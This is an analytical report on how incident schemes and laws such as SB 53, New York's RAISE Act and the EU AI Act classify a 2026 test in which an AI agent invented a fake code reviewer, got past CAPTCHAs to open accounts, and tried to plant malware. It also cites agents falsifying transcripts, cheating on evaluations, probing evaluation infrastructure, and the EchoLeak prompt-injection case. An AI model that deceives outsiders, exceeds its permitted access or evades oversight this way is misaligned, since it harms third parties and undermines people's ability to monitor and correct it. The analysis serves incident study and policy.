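The agent's overreach seems clear, since it opened accounts it was not meant to have and attacked a project that nobody had named as a target. But the word "knowingly" makes the score depend on what the agent believed. A rater who thinks the agent believed the maintainers were participants in the exercise would give a lower score.

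The deception score is more surprising, because an elaborate attempt to deceive an outsider could score fairly low. The tiers are based on the oversight needed, and the agent hid its plan from the maintainer but not from AISI. Its reasoning showed that it intended to space out the two posts, and anyone monitoring the transcript could have found this.

The sign-ups would count as overreach with little or no deception. The persona the user ordered doesn't qualify for the catalogue, because the agent did what the user wanted.

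Ranking overreach by how difficult the act would be for a person also works badly for the sign-ups. CAPTCHAs are designed to be easy for people, so passing one would rank near the bottom of its tier, but it is notable because a machine got past a check meant to stop machines. Inventing a second reviewer is easy for a person too, so it would also rank low.

### Rating actions by the harm they could cause

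AISI assessed each of the 19 unsanctioned events for its potential to cause real-world harm. Its post doesn't give a scale, but the principle is to consider what an action could have caused separately from what it did cause. The attempt to deceive a maintainer with a false reviewer failed, but its potential for harm was high because other people's software would have included malware if the maintainer had believed the reviewer.

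The sign-ups are harder to rate. By themselves, they gave six companies an unwanted customer. They also helped the agent put attack code on a public server. The attack failed, but OpenAI lists the upload among AISI's reasons for calling the activity unsanctioned. A rater would probably rank the sign-ups well below the false reviewer.

The ordered persona could do as much harm as the false reviewer, since the maintainer would be approving the same code. Rating by harm is attractive partly because raters don't need to know what the agent believed or who gave the order.

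The rating depends on whether a rater scores each action separately or the campaign as a whole. The endorsement installed nothing and only made approval of the pull request more likely, so someone who scored it alone might call it minor, while someone who scored the whole campaign would call it serious. Since most of the 19 actions belonged to one campaign, rating each separately probably counts some of the same danger several times.

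### Cheating in evaluations

AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* on 21 July 2026, four days before the runs began. It defines cheating as an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action that a model takes to reach its goal through a shortcut or workaround the task should not permit. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", so a rater needs only the task's rules and the transcript.

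AISI uses a language model to label whole runs and individual actions. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known examples of cheating to estimate how many it misses. They treat the resulting figures as lower bounds. Every model they tested sometimes tried to cheat. Asking the models directly didn't work well as an alternative, because they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said it was allowed.

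Under this definition, the false reviewer, the sign-ups and looking up the answer online are all cheating. The category is broad enough to also include AISI's most striking example, in which a model was given a test that was impossible because of a configuration mistake. The model ran code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

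Like the July runs that followed, that case involved a misconfigured test, an outside service and an alert. AISI described it in a paragraph of a post about cheating, and two weeks later published a full incident report on the July runs. The most important difference is that the July agents also targeted outsiders, a factor that isn't part of the definition of cheating.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a separate rubric to find cheating on each benchmark, or standard set of test tasks (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The rubric has a category for each known way of cheating on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude, plus a general "other" category. Three AI models review each transcript alongside information about the intended solution. For every category that applies,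 they give a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages.

CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, so one very confident reviewer can outweigh two doubtful ones. For example, scores of 9, 5 and 1 would pass, while 6, 4 and 4 would not. Reviewers can also add an "unintended solution" flag when the cheating led directly to a successful result.

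This last feature suits CAISI's purpose, which is to find out whether it can trust a score, but it would not help much with the July cases. Neither the false reviewer nor the sign-ups would get the flag, because both attempts failed and left the score unaffected. The false reviewer would go under "other" unless somebody had already thought of fake reviewers when writing the rubric. Neither scheme covers the ordered persona when it happens outside a test. If an evaluator gave the order as part of a test, obeying it would be the intended solution.

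### Kinds of deception

The survey *AI Deception* divides deceptive behaviour into three overlapping classes:

- **Behavioural-signalling deception** misleads people directly through what a system says or does. It includes deliberate underperformance in tests (known as sandbagging), bluffing, feints, flattery, and impressive-sounding text that hides misinformation.
- **Internal process deception** is a mismatch between how a system really reaches its decisions and what it shows. Examples are explanations that don't match the real reasoning and promises that the system's actions contradict. Reward hacking is also here, along with reward tampering, in which a system alters the way its own performance is measured.
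- **Goal-environment deception** manipulates the system's surroundings or other agents to escape oversight. A model might pretend to share its developers' aims during training, or several AI systems might secretly coordinate.

The false reviewer belongs in the behavioural-signalling class because the agent told a person something untrue, but none of the listed subtypes is impersonation. It may also belong under goal-environment deception, because the agent tampered with the review process around the maintainer. The two accounts resemble secret collusion, but collusion requires more than one AI system, and here a single agent pretended to be two people.

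The survey also defines five levels of risk, which rise with the length of the interaction and the number of people affected. It places GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker at level 1, "cognitive misleading", as an example of fraud. The false reviewer looks like a more serious version of the same behaviour. But level 3, "objective misgeneralization", includes models that hide backdoors in software or misrepresent contributions to shared code, which also describes the July campaign. Raters could reasonably choose either level, depending on whether they focused on the lie or the software.

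Whether the sign-ups count as deception depends largely on what can be deceived. The survey allows the receiver of a false signal to be another AI system or an automated evaluator, so a rater could count a CAPTCHA as a receiver. But the survey's definition also requires the receiver to form a belief and act reasonably on it, which is hard to say of a CAPTCHA.

The persona the user ordered can qualify as deception, because the definition doesn't depend on who chose the lie. But the definition requires a benefit to the system, so a rater has to count completing the user's request as a benefit. When discussing causes, the survey distinguishes "programmed" deception, which follows from an objective somebody set, from deception that emerges without such an objective. This distinction would separate the ordered persona from the false reviewer, but the taxonomy doesn't include it.

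### Classifying the causes

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published descriptions of AI risks, classifies the cause of each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI caused the harm), intent (whether the harm was deliberate) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment).

MIT also runs an incident tracker in which a language model applies these codes to reports from a public database. According to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the model also assigns each incident to one of seven risk domains and one of 24 subdomains, rates its severity for ten types of harm, and gives it a risk level under the EU's AI Act.

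The ordered persona is easy to code because a human caused it deliberately after deployment, and its domain is malicious actors. For the false reviewer, the entity is the AI and the domain is presumably AI system safety, failures and limitations. Intent is harder to code, because the agent planned the endorsement but neither AISI nor Anthropic wanted it. "Intentional" suggests that somebody directed it, while "unintentional" groups it with software crashes. Timing is also unclear, because the behaviour occurred in a test of a model that selected organisations could already use.

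Another problem is that the AI Incident Database treats the whole AISI incident as one case. Its *Supply chains* page lists 19 actions by agents running on two companies' models as Incident 1633. IST likewise gave the incident a single level on its loss-of-control scale. MIT's tracker requires one choice per category, so the false reviewer and the sign-ups would receive the same codes. MIT suggests a future version could score each category's relevance, which would help with incidents that mix several kinds of behaviour.

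Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow instead from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes. They look for three kinds of factors:

- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions and scaffolding.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, including how someone defined the task, which tools the agent had and what information it encountered.
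- **Cognitive errors** are faults in what the agent noticed, how it understood it, what it decided or how it carried out the decision. The researchers use the term for observable faults, without assuming a human-like mind.

They also specify which records an investigator needs. For example, a user's prompt helps identify contextual factors, and a log of changes to the model helps identify system factors. Reasoning text and actions can help identify all three types of factor.

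They demonstrate the method on EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The scaffolding had not filtered out the instructions (a system factor), and an attacker had put them in an inbox that Copilot could read (a contextual factor). The cognitive error was unclear from the public record. Copilot may have confused the attacker's commands with its user's, or it may have recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway.

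In the false reviewer case, one possible system factor is Anthropic's decision to leave some environments with impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. Contextual factors include open internet access and the lack of any instruction about social engineering. The agent made an error of understanding when it mistook an unrelated project for part of the exercise, and an error of decision-making when it chose to invent a supporter.

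The sign-ups involved a different mix of factors. One contextual factor was the access token that another agent had left in public. The agent also made an execution error by setting up its server so that no normal system would contact it, which happened to protect everyone else. Ezell and colleagues want developers to record how an agent gained access to a tool, including by creating its own account, and any bot-detection system that caused an error. None of the other schemes covers sign-ups as explicitly.

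In the case where the user ordered the persona, the user's instruction is the main contextual factor, and the agent's failure to refuse it could be a decision-making error. The framework can therefore cover all three cases, but it explains incidents and doesn't rank them by severity.

### The three cases side by side

| Scheme | False reviewer | Sign-ups | Ordered persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, overreach | Yes, if the agent knew it was out of scope | Yes | No place |
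| METR, deception | Low if only hiding from the operator counts | Little or none | No place |
| AISI, potential harm | High, as part of the campaign | Lower | Same as the false reviewer |
| AISI, cheating | Yes | Yes | No place |
| CAISI, cheating | Probably "other" | Probably "other" | No place |
| *AI Deception* | Behavioural signalling, perhaps goal-environment | Only if a CAPTCHA can be deceived | Behavioural signalling |
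| MIT, causes | AI; intent and timing disputable | AI; intent and timing disputable | Human, intentional, after deployment |
| Ezell and colleagues | All three kinds of factors | Mostly contextual, plus an execution error | Mostly the user's instruction |

The schemes differ most in how they classify a persona that the operator ordered the agent to adopt. METR and the two testing institutes start from what the operator authorised, so for them an agent that lies on request has done nothing wrong. A rater who starts from the effect on the maintainer treats the ordered persona and the false reviewer alike. MIT's codes separate these two cases most clearly, because the entity and domain codes both depend on whether a person was behind the harm.

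### Whether two raters would agree

A scheme is of little use for counting if raters apply it differently. MIT tested this in a small pilot by asking two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to classify the same ten incidents independently. For ratings with a natural order, it measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

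Disagreement here is the average squared gap between the two ratings, so a pair of ratings at tiers 1 and 4 adds nine times as much disagreement as a pair one tier apart.

Agreement between the reviewers was 0.31 on severity of harm, conventionally called "fair", and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, called "moderate", even though they had the same instructions and reports. These figures are rough because they cover only ten incidents, but they suggest that a severity score from a single rater deserves little weight. AISI's rating of potential harm is open to the same doubt and may be harder to apply, since raters have to imagine events that didn't happen.

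*Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives no figure for agreement between raters. Even a high figure could hide disagreement about the worst cases. Suppose two raters each decide that five of METR's 44 incidents could have fooled a user on closer review, but only three incidents are on both lists. The raters agree on 40 of the 44, or 91%, but kappa is only about 0.55, because most incidents are easy to rule out and the raters would often agree about those by chance.

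A separate concern is that METR's AI grader, Claude Opus 4.7, scores a list that includes seven incidents from its own system card and 14 involving other Anthropic models. There is no evidence that it favours them, and METR limits the effect of any bias by letting it move an incident only within its tier. But when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. Regrading the list with another developer's model would be an easy way to check for bias.

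MIT's pilot gives some support for using AI graders in general. MIT compared eight models' labels with those its two reviewers agreed on after discussion. On severity, domain and causes, several models matched the agreed labels at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because a label two people have discussed is probably less erratic than one person's first judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the most consistent model, giving the same answer in 94% of repeated ratings on average, against 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But a consistent grader can still be wrong, for example if it always ignores lies to outsiders.

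MIT also warns that language models sometimes invent details and that their scores can cluster in a narrow range. Clustering would matter for METR, which asks its grader to make fine distinctions within a tier. CAISI's use of three reviewers offers some protection against one model's quirks, but not against a mistake that all three share.

### Who is being deceived

METR's description of deception doesn't specify whom the agent is hiding from, so read literally, it could cover concealing evidence from a maintainer. But the rest of the scheme suggests that METR means users and overseers, since the catalogue includes only actions against the user's intention and METR singles out the five cases that might have fooled the user.

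*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes measures of "overselling", where an agent makes its work look more complete or better checked than it is, and "monitor evasion", where it weakens oversight or review of its work. In October 2026, METR warned in a post that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and called on developers to protect the tools that record what agents do.

This fits the purpose of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether agents inside an AI company could run without people's knowledge or permission and survive an attempt to shut them down. For that purpose, a lie to a stranger matters mainly if it also hides what the agent is doing from the company. By this standard, the agents in the Hugging Face attack that developed ways to falsify their transcripts were probably more worrying than the false reviewer, because they were corrupting records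 that oversight depends on.

A maintainer cannot see those records. To cover such outsiders, METR could keep its existing axis and add a second deception score for how hard it would be for the target to discover the lie. The false reviewer would then score low for hiding from the operator and higher for hiding from the maintainer. The ordered persona would get the same maintainer score as the false reviewer but no operator score, and the sign-ups would score close to zero on both.

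Tests that measure these behaviours separately can miss cases that combine them. In June, AISI introduced RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when asked. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The false reviewer case combined a supply-chain attack with a false identity, but nobody is known to have asked the second account whether it was an AI. An agent that always answers that question honestly could still invent a reviewer.

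### Behaviour, cause and harm under one label

Some labels describe what an agent did, others why it did it, and others what damage resulted. *AI Deception* mixes these kinds of label, using both bluffing, which is a behaviour, and reward hacking, which is usually an explanation of behaviour. Its risk level "objective misgeneralization" is named after a cause, a system learning a different goal from the one its developers intended, but includes accounting fraud and hidden backdoors, which could have other causes.

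Mixing behaviour with its cause makes it harder to learn from the records. If raters call something deception only when it comes from misalignment, nobody can use the database to find out how often misalignment causes deception, because every recorded case will have that cause by definition. The count would also omit cases where someone ordered the agent to adopt a false persona. If raters instead file all false reviewers together without recording whether someone ordered them, a rise in the total could mean either that models are getting worse or that criminals are using them more.

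Separate entries would avoid this. A rater could record that an agent created a second account to endorse its own code, that the target was an outsider, that no user had asked for it, and that success would have spread malware. Another entry could record what the agent believed, with "unknown" allowed. More entries would give raters more chances to disagree, but they should find it easier to agree on the factual ones than on an overall severity score.

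Outsiders are least able to fill in the entry about who asked for the deception. Ezell and colleagues point out that public incident databases rely on news articles and voluntary reports, which usually leave out the agent's instructions and reasoning. In 2025, they noted that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a policy violation. If a maintainer takes six weeks to realise that a reviewer was fake, and nothing was flagged in the meantime, the record showing whether someone ordered the persona or the agent invented it may already have been deleted.

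## How laws and incident-reporting rules classify such behaviour

If developers had to report such cases promptly, a regulator would get at least some of the evidence before anyone deleted it. California already requires reports of the most serious incidents involving powerful models, and New York and Illinois have passed laws that define these incidents the same way. The definition includes deception by an AI model, but only when the model deceives its developer. None of the three laws seems to have required anyone to report AISI's July incident, mainly because the agent lied to someone else.

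### California's definition

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the reporting section, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. The report needs only the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

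An analysis by the California State Assembly lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised, which means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

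The July campaign did none of this. The remaining kind concerns deception, and it is the only one that can cover an incident in which nobody got hurt. It has five conditions, and an incident must meet all of them:

1. The model "uses deceptive techniques".
2. It uses them "against the frontier developer".
3. Its purpose is to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
4. This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
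5. The way it happens "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

SB 53's whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, uses a slightly wider definition. It counts theft of model weights even if the theft damages only property, and its deception clause extends to models trained with less computing power. The five conditions are otherwise the same.

### The July campaign, condition by condition

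The false reviewer meets the first condition. The maintainer doesn't seem to have believed the endorsement, but a technique can be deceptive even if it fails. This makes the clause easier to satisfy here than the academic definitions that require a false belief.

The case fails the second condition because the agent tried to deceive a maintainer and other GitHub users rather than its developer, Anthropic. Extending "developer" to include AISI, which ran the test, wouldn't help much, because the agent doesn't seem to have hidden its plans from AISI.

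It fails the third condition for a similar reason. The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks and tried to get past a project's code review, but Anthropic runs neither. AISI had already switched off the Anthropic filters that might have stopped the agent.

The fourth condition is probably met, but that depends on how narrowly one reads "this behavior". AISI says it designed the test to elicit hacking and did not anticipate that agents would direct their actions at real people. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, take a similar view of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's test was also about hacking, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. A developer could reply that social engineering is a normal part of hacking, so a test of hacking at full strength is designed to elicit that too.

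It is unclear whether the fifth condition is met. The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which fairly describes what the agent attempted, but only if the attack could do harm on the required scale. Malware in a library that hospitals or banks rely on might come close to that scale, but malware in an obscure project would not. One could also argue that an agent that keeps up such a campaign for more than a day shows what a later model might do with a bigger target. Arnold and Llerena think this condition is the hardest to satisfy in the Hugging Face case. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so a loose reading of the condition would cover almost anything.

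An incident must meet every condition in SB 53 to be reportable. The campaign did not, so Anthropic had no duty to report it. AISI had no duty either, because the law places it on whoever trained the model. As far as published accounts show, GPT-5.6 Sol did not deceive a person in AISI's test, so OpenAI had no deception to report.

### The Hugging Face attack under the same clause

California said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also reports that the law didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

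Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They wrote in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found falsified transcripts, which make the attack a better fit for the first three conditions than the July campaign at AISI was. One can still dispute whether the automated scorer that the transcripts were meant to fool counts as "monitoring", and the condition about catastrophic risk would still be hard to meet.

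Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill, but since the summer they have called for strengthening SB 53.

SB 1047 would also have fit AISI's case better. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways its user had not requested, regardless of whom it deceived or whether it deceived anyone. But the behaviour also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and that requirement would still have been an obstacle.

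### New York's version

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the July campaign. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same five conditions, and the campaign would not meet the same two.

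A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. The developer therefore can't wait until it is certain. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

The Act is also inconsistent about whom it protects from a model. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model evading the control of its developer "or user", but the deception clause mentions only the developer, so it does not cover an agent that lies only to its user. AISI was arguably a user of Mythos 5. The omission matters more for ordinary customers, who are the people agents most often deceived in the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected.

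The Act mentions deceiving outsiders only once, in the same list of risks. The list includes unsupervised conduct that would be "theft by false pretense" if a human did it. But such a fraud counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage.

Under the New York Act, giving a model to an outside body mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it. This probably doesn't affect incident reporting, because developers must report any critical safety incident involving their frontier models, deployed or not. It would affect the Act's other requirements, such as the requirement that a large developer publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new model.

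Even if an incident were reportable, the public would learn little about it. Both states exempt the reports from their public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised, aggregated information, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. By contrast, AISI voluntarily published a 35-page technical report within a week of the alert. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI also briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day of the alert.

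### The European Union's AI Act and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident by its consequences. An AI system must have directly or indirectly caused one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

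Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

AISI found no resulting harm, so three of these consequences are easy to rule out, but a breach of fundamental rights is harder to exclude. The agent researched the maintainers and wrote to them under invented names, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. If one of the maintainers lives in the EU (NSFOCUS mentions that one speaks Danish), a lawyer could argue that this was a breach. That would be an odd basis for a report, because the same argument would apply if the agent had used its own name. The duty to report would also apply only if Anthropic had put Mythos 5 on the EU market, which it may have done by inviting European organisations to use it.

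The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks that they must always assess. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the July campaign bears on the others:

- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the Code mentions deception as one possible source. AISI could still shut the agents down once it noticed the problem. It is harder to say that it was reliably directing them before that.
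- **Harmful manipulation** means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. A volunteer maintainer doesn't sound like either. But whoever approves changes to a library as popular as matplotlib makes decisions that affect a very large number of computers.
- **Cyber offence** covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The attempt to plant malware is closest to this one, though it was probably too small to qualify by itself.

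The Code uses these categories to assess risks, so putting the campaign in one of them does not create a duty to report it. A developer could reasonably use the campaign as evidence under all three.

The AI Act also directly addresses impersonation. If a system is meant to interact directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, five days after AISI stopped its runs.

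The rule might not have covered the agent even if it had applied earlier. AISI had set the agent up to attack simulated computers, and nobody meant it to interact with people. The rule's wording fits a customer service chatbot, which is designed to talk to customers, much better than an agent that unexpectedly emails someone. Even where the rule applies, labelling an agent as AI doesn't reveal that its claim to be independent is false.

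### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, because the same fault can cause either, and near misses are more common. AISI's case was a near miss. American state laws cover near misses only under the deception clause, and the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes them because it requires some actual consequence.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards. In definitions it published in 2024, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harms are broadly those in the EU's list, but they don't have to be serious. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

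The July campaign was clearly a hazard, because the malware could have reached other people's computers if the maintainer had approved the code. It is less clear whether it was an incident. Some of the agent's code ran on a stranger's system and several people lost time, but AISI did not count any of this as harm.

One can apply the OECD's terms without settling whom the agent deceived, what it believed or what AISI designed the test to elicit. The drawback is that "hazard" is broad enough that it would probably also cover GPT-5.6 Sol's public server loaded with attack code, and might cover a badly configured sandbox. The terms also don't require anyone to report anything.

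| Rule | Who must report | Does the July campaign qualify? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, within 15 days | No | The agent did not deceive its developer |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer, within 72 hours | No | The agent did not deceive its developer |
| AI Act, serious incident | The model's provider | Probably not | No serious harm, but a breach of rights is arguable |
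| AI Act, telling people about AI | Nobody, as this is a rule about design | Probably not | Nobody meant the agent to interact with people |
| OECD, hazard | Nobody | Yes | It could plausibly have led to harm |

### METR's proposal for independent investigations

A few lines about an incident won't explain why an agent behaved as it did. On 28 July 2026, the day AISI discovered its own incident, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. Under the proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, companies would systematically log cases in which agents clearly violated developers' or users' intentions, and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

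METR wants investigators to ask two sets of questions. One is about the behaviour itself:

- Which models were involved, under what conditions, and with what safeguards?
- How did the agent's reasoning develop during the incident?
- Did it actively try to deceive people, and did several copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse in other circumstances?

The other set of questions is about causes. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the cause.

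To answer these questions, researchers with access to the models would try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also need the training data, interviews with staff, and either complete transcripts or the original test environments.

In the AISI case, no single organisation could provide all of this. AISI has the transcripts and employs the people who ran the test, so it can help with most of the questions about behaviour, but Anthropic has the training data. When AISI announced METR's review in August, AISI and METR were still working out its scope. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers Anthropic's own four incidents. Unless Anthropic also opens its training records for the July case, METR may be able to describe the deception in detail but not find out where it came from.

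The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of the proposal. According to the opening of METR's account, reposted by beSpacific (2026), the investigation did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the attack. OpenAI agreed to the visit but could have refused it.

In a commentary that Common Dreams quotes, Arnold and Llerena argue that the United States needs a federal body with its own experts that can compel companies to hand over documents and testimony after serious AI incidents, and can work with outside organisations such as METR. They write that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that in Congress, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, and METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate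 on 30 September.

An American body would have been of limited use in the AISI case, because the test took place in Britain and the tester was part of the British government. A British equivalent would have to be independent of the department that AISI belongs to.

### Whether deception needs a legal category of its own

With a small amendment, legislators could bring the July campaign much closer to falling under SB 53. If the clause covered deceptive techniques against any person and no longer required an attempt to subvert the developer's controls, only the condition about catastrophic risk would still exclude the campaign.

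The best reason to require reports of agents deceiving outsiders is that such deception is unlikely to come to light otherwise. A company whose server has been attacked can examine its own logs, but a maintainer who accepts a fake review may never find out, because only those who hold the agent's transcripts could tell them. Required reports would also begin to provide counts that researchers lack, including how often agents deceive outsiders without being told to.

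But the new clause would need some other limit, because agents often make misleading statements. The Loss of Control Observatory found hundreds of incidents in July from users' posts on X alone, and a developer searching its own transcripts would presumably find many more. If every false claim to have finished a task were reportable, officials would struggle to find the cases that matter. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that even SB 53's existing duties could become an administrative formality, citing the quarterly summary of internal risk assessments that companies must file even when nothing has changed. This objection is weaker for reports triggered by unusual events, as long as those events remain rare.

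Arnold and Llerena have a more basic objection to relying on deception. Whether an agent deceived anyone can depend on facts that only an investigation would reveal, but the purpose of a report is to let officials know there is something to investigate. They would keep deception and loss of control as sufficient but not necessary reasons to report. The main test would be whether the information is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. An event could qualify because it was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field, or revealed a failure of safety or security.

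The July campaign would qualify on all three grounds, and nobody would first have to decide what the agent believed about the maintainer. The same test would cover the attack on Hugging Face and Opus 4.7's attacks on a real company, which a category for deceiving outsiders would mostly exclude. This test seems better for deciding what companies must report. The reporting form could still ask whether the agent misled anyone, whom it misled and whether anybody had told it to, so that officials could count such cases separately.

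Ciaran Martin's warning against legislating after every incident is also an argument against creating a dedicated category. SB 53's drafters had in mind a model that deceives its own developer, but within a year an agent was deceiving a maintainer instead. A clause written for fake code reviewers might become outdated just as quickly. However, the clearer civil liability that Martin prefers does little to reveal near misses, because people who have suffered no loss seldom sue.

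If reporting rules are widened, a company could test less to avoid finding behaviour it would have to report. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for risk assessments wherever reports depend on those assessments. They would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and send a brief notice first if a full report would interfere with containing an incident.

The proposals now before lawmakers mostly go in this broader direction. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Eight days later, the Governor of California's office announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let the state order an emergency shutdown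 (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations are not yet law. In Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The July campaign would probably count as a safety incident, depending on how the bill defines the term.

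Expanding the definition won't help much if only developers have to report. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its incident. New York's 72-hour reporting period would have started only when OpenAI learned what had happened, however long AISI had known. AISI went public the day after telling OpenAI, but a private testing company might tell only its client. California and New York both let members of the public file reports, so a tester or a maintainer could file one. The state offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review anyone else's.
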